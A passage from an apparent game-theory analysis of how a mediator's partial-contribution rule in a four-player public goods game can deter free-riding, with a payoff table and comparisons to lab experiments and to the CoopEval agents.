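The same reasoning that gave 75% in Ivanov and colleagues' game works for any public goods game. Suppose the mediator contributes a share q of each member's endowment when one of the n players stays out. The outsider earns w + a(n − 1)qw, and would earn anw by joining, so staying out doesn't pay if

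q ≤ (an − 1) / [a(n − 1)]

This limit is 50% in the low-return game and 82% in the high-return game. The table shows the effects different rules would have in the low-return game if the mediator were free.

| Contribution per member when three delegate | Each member earns | The outsider earns | The outsider would earn by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 24 | 44 | 32 |
| 10 tokens | 22 | 32 | 32 |
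| 8 tokens | 21.6 | 29.6 | 32 |
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 32 |

Suppose the mediator follows the 8-token rule and contributes nothing if fewer than three players delegate. A selfish player then never does worse by delegating than by staying out, and does better whenever at least two others delegate. Players who leave together don't gain either, because even three of them cooperating on their own would earn only 24 each. CoopEval's agents could not propose such a rule, because their mediators could contribute only everything or nothing.

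This is a milder version of what participants did in Amsterdam when they voted down partial institutions. Selfish players might not carry out a threat to vote no, whereas the mediator reduces its contributions automatically. The members also lose less if the threat fails, because they earn 21.6 tokens instead of 20. Under the 8-token rule, the three members earn more on average than with a mediator that always contributes everything and leaves one player outside, as long as the chance that the fourth refuses is below 77%. For a rule that contributes nothing unless everyone joins, that chance must be below 67%.

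The rule doesn't make a partial coalition fairer relative to what its members gain, because contributing less reduces their gain and the outsider's lead in the same proportion. A member with an α above 0.6 would therefore still prefer no contributions. The rule improves fairness only if it leads the outsider to join.

It also works only if the members can't easily change it. Once the fourth player has refused, the other three would each gain 2.4 tokens by switching to a mediator that contributes everything. If the fourth expects them to switch, it can safely hold out, as some players in Hamburg seem to have done when there was a second attempt. Before anyone decides whether to delegate, members could prevent this by fixing the program for a set period. But some agents may be unable to join, for example because their owners don't allow them to delegate decisions. A fixed program would then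 cost each member 2.4 tokens a round without getting the agent to join.
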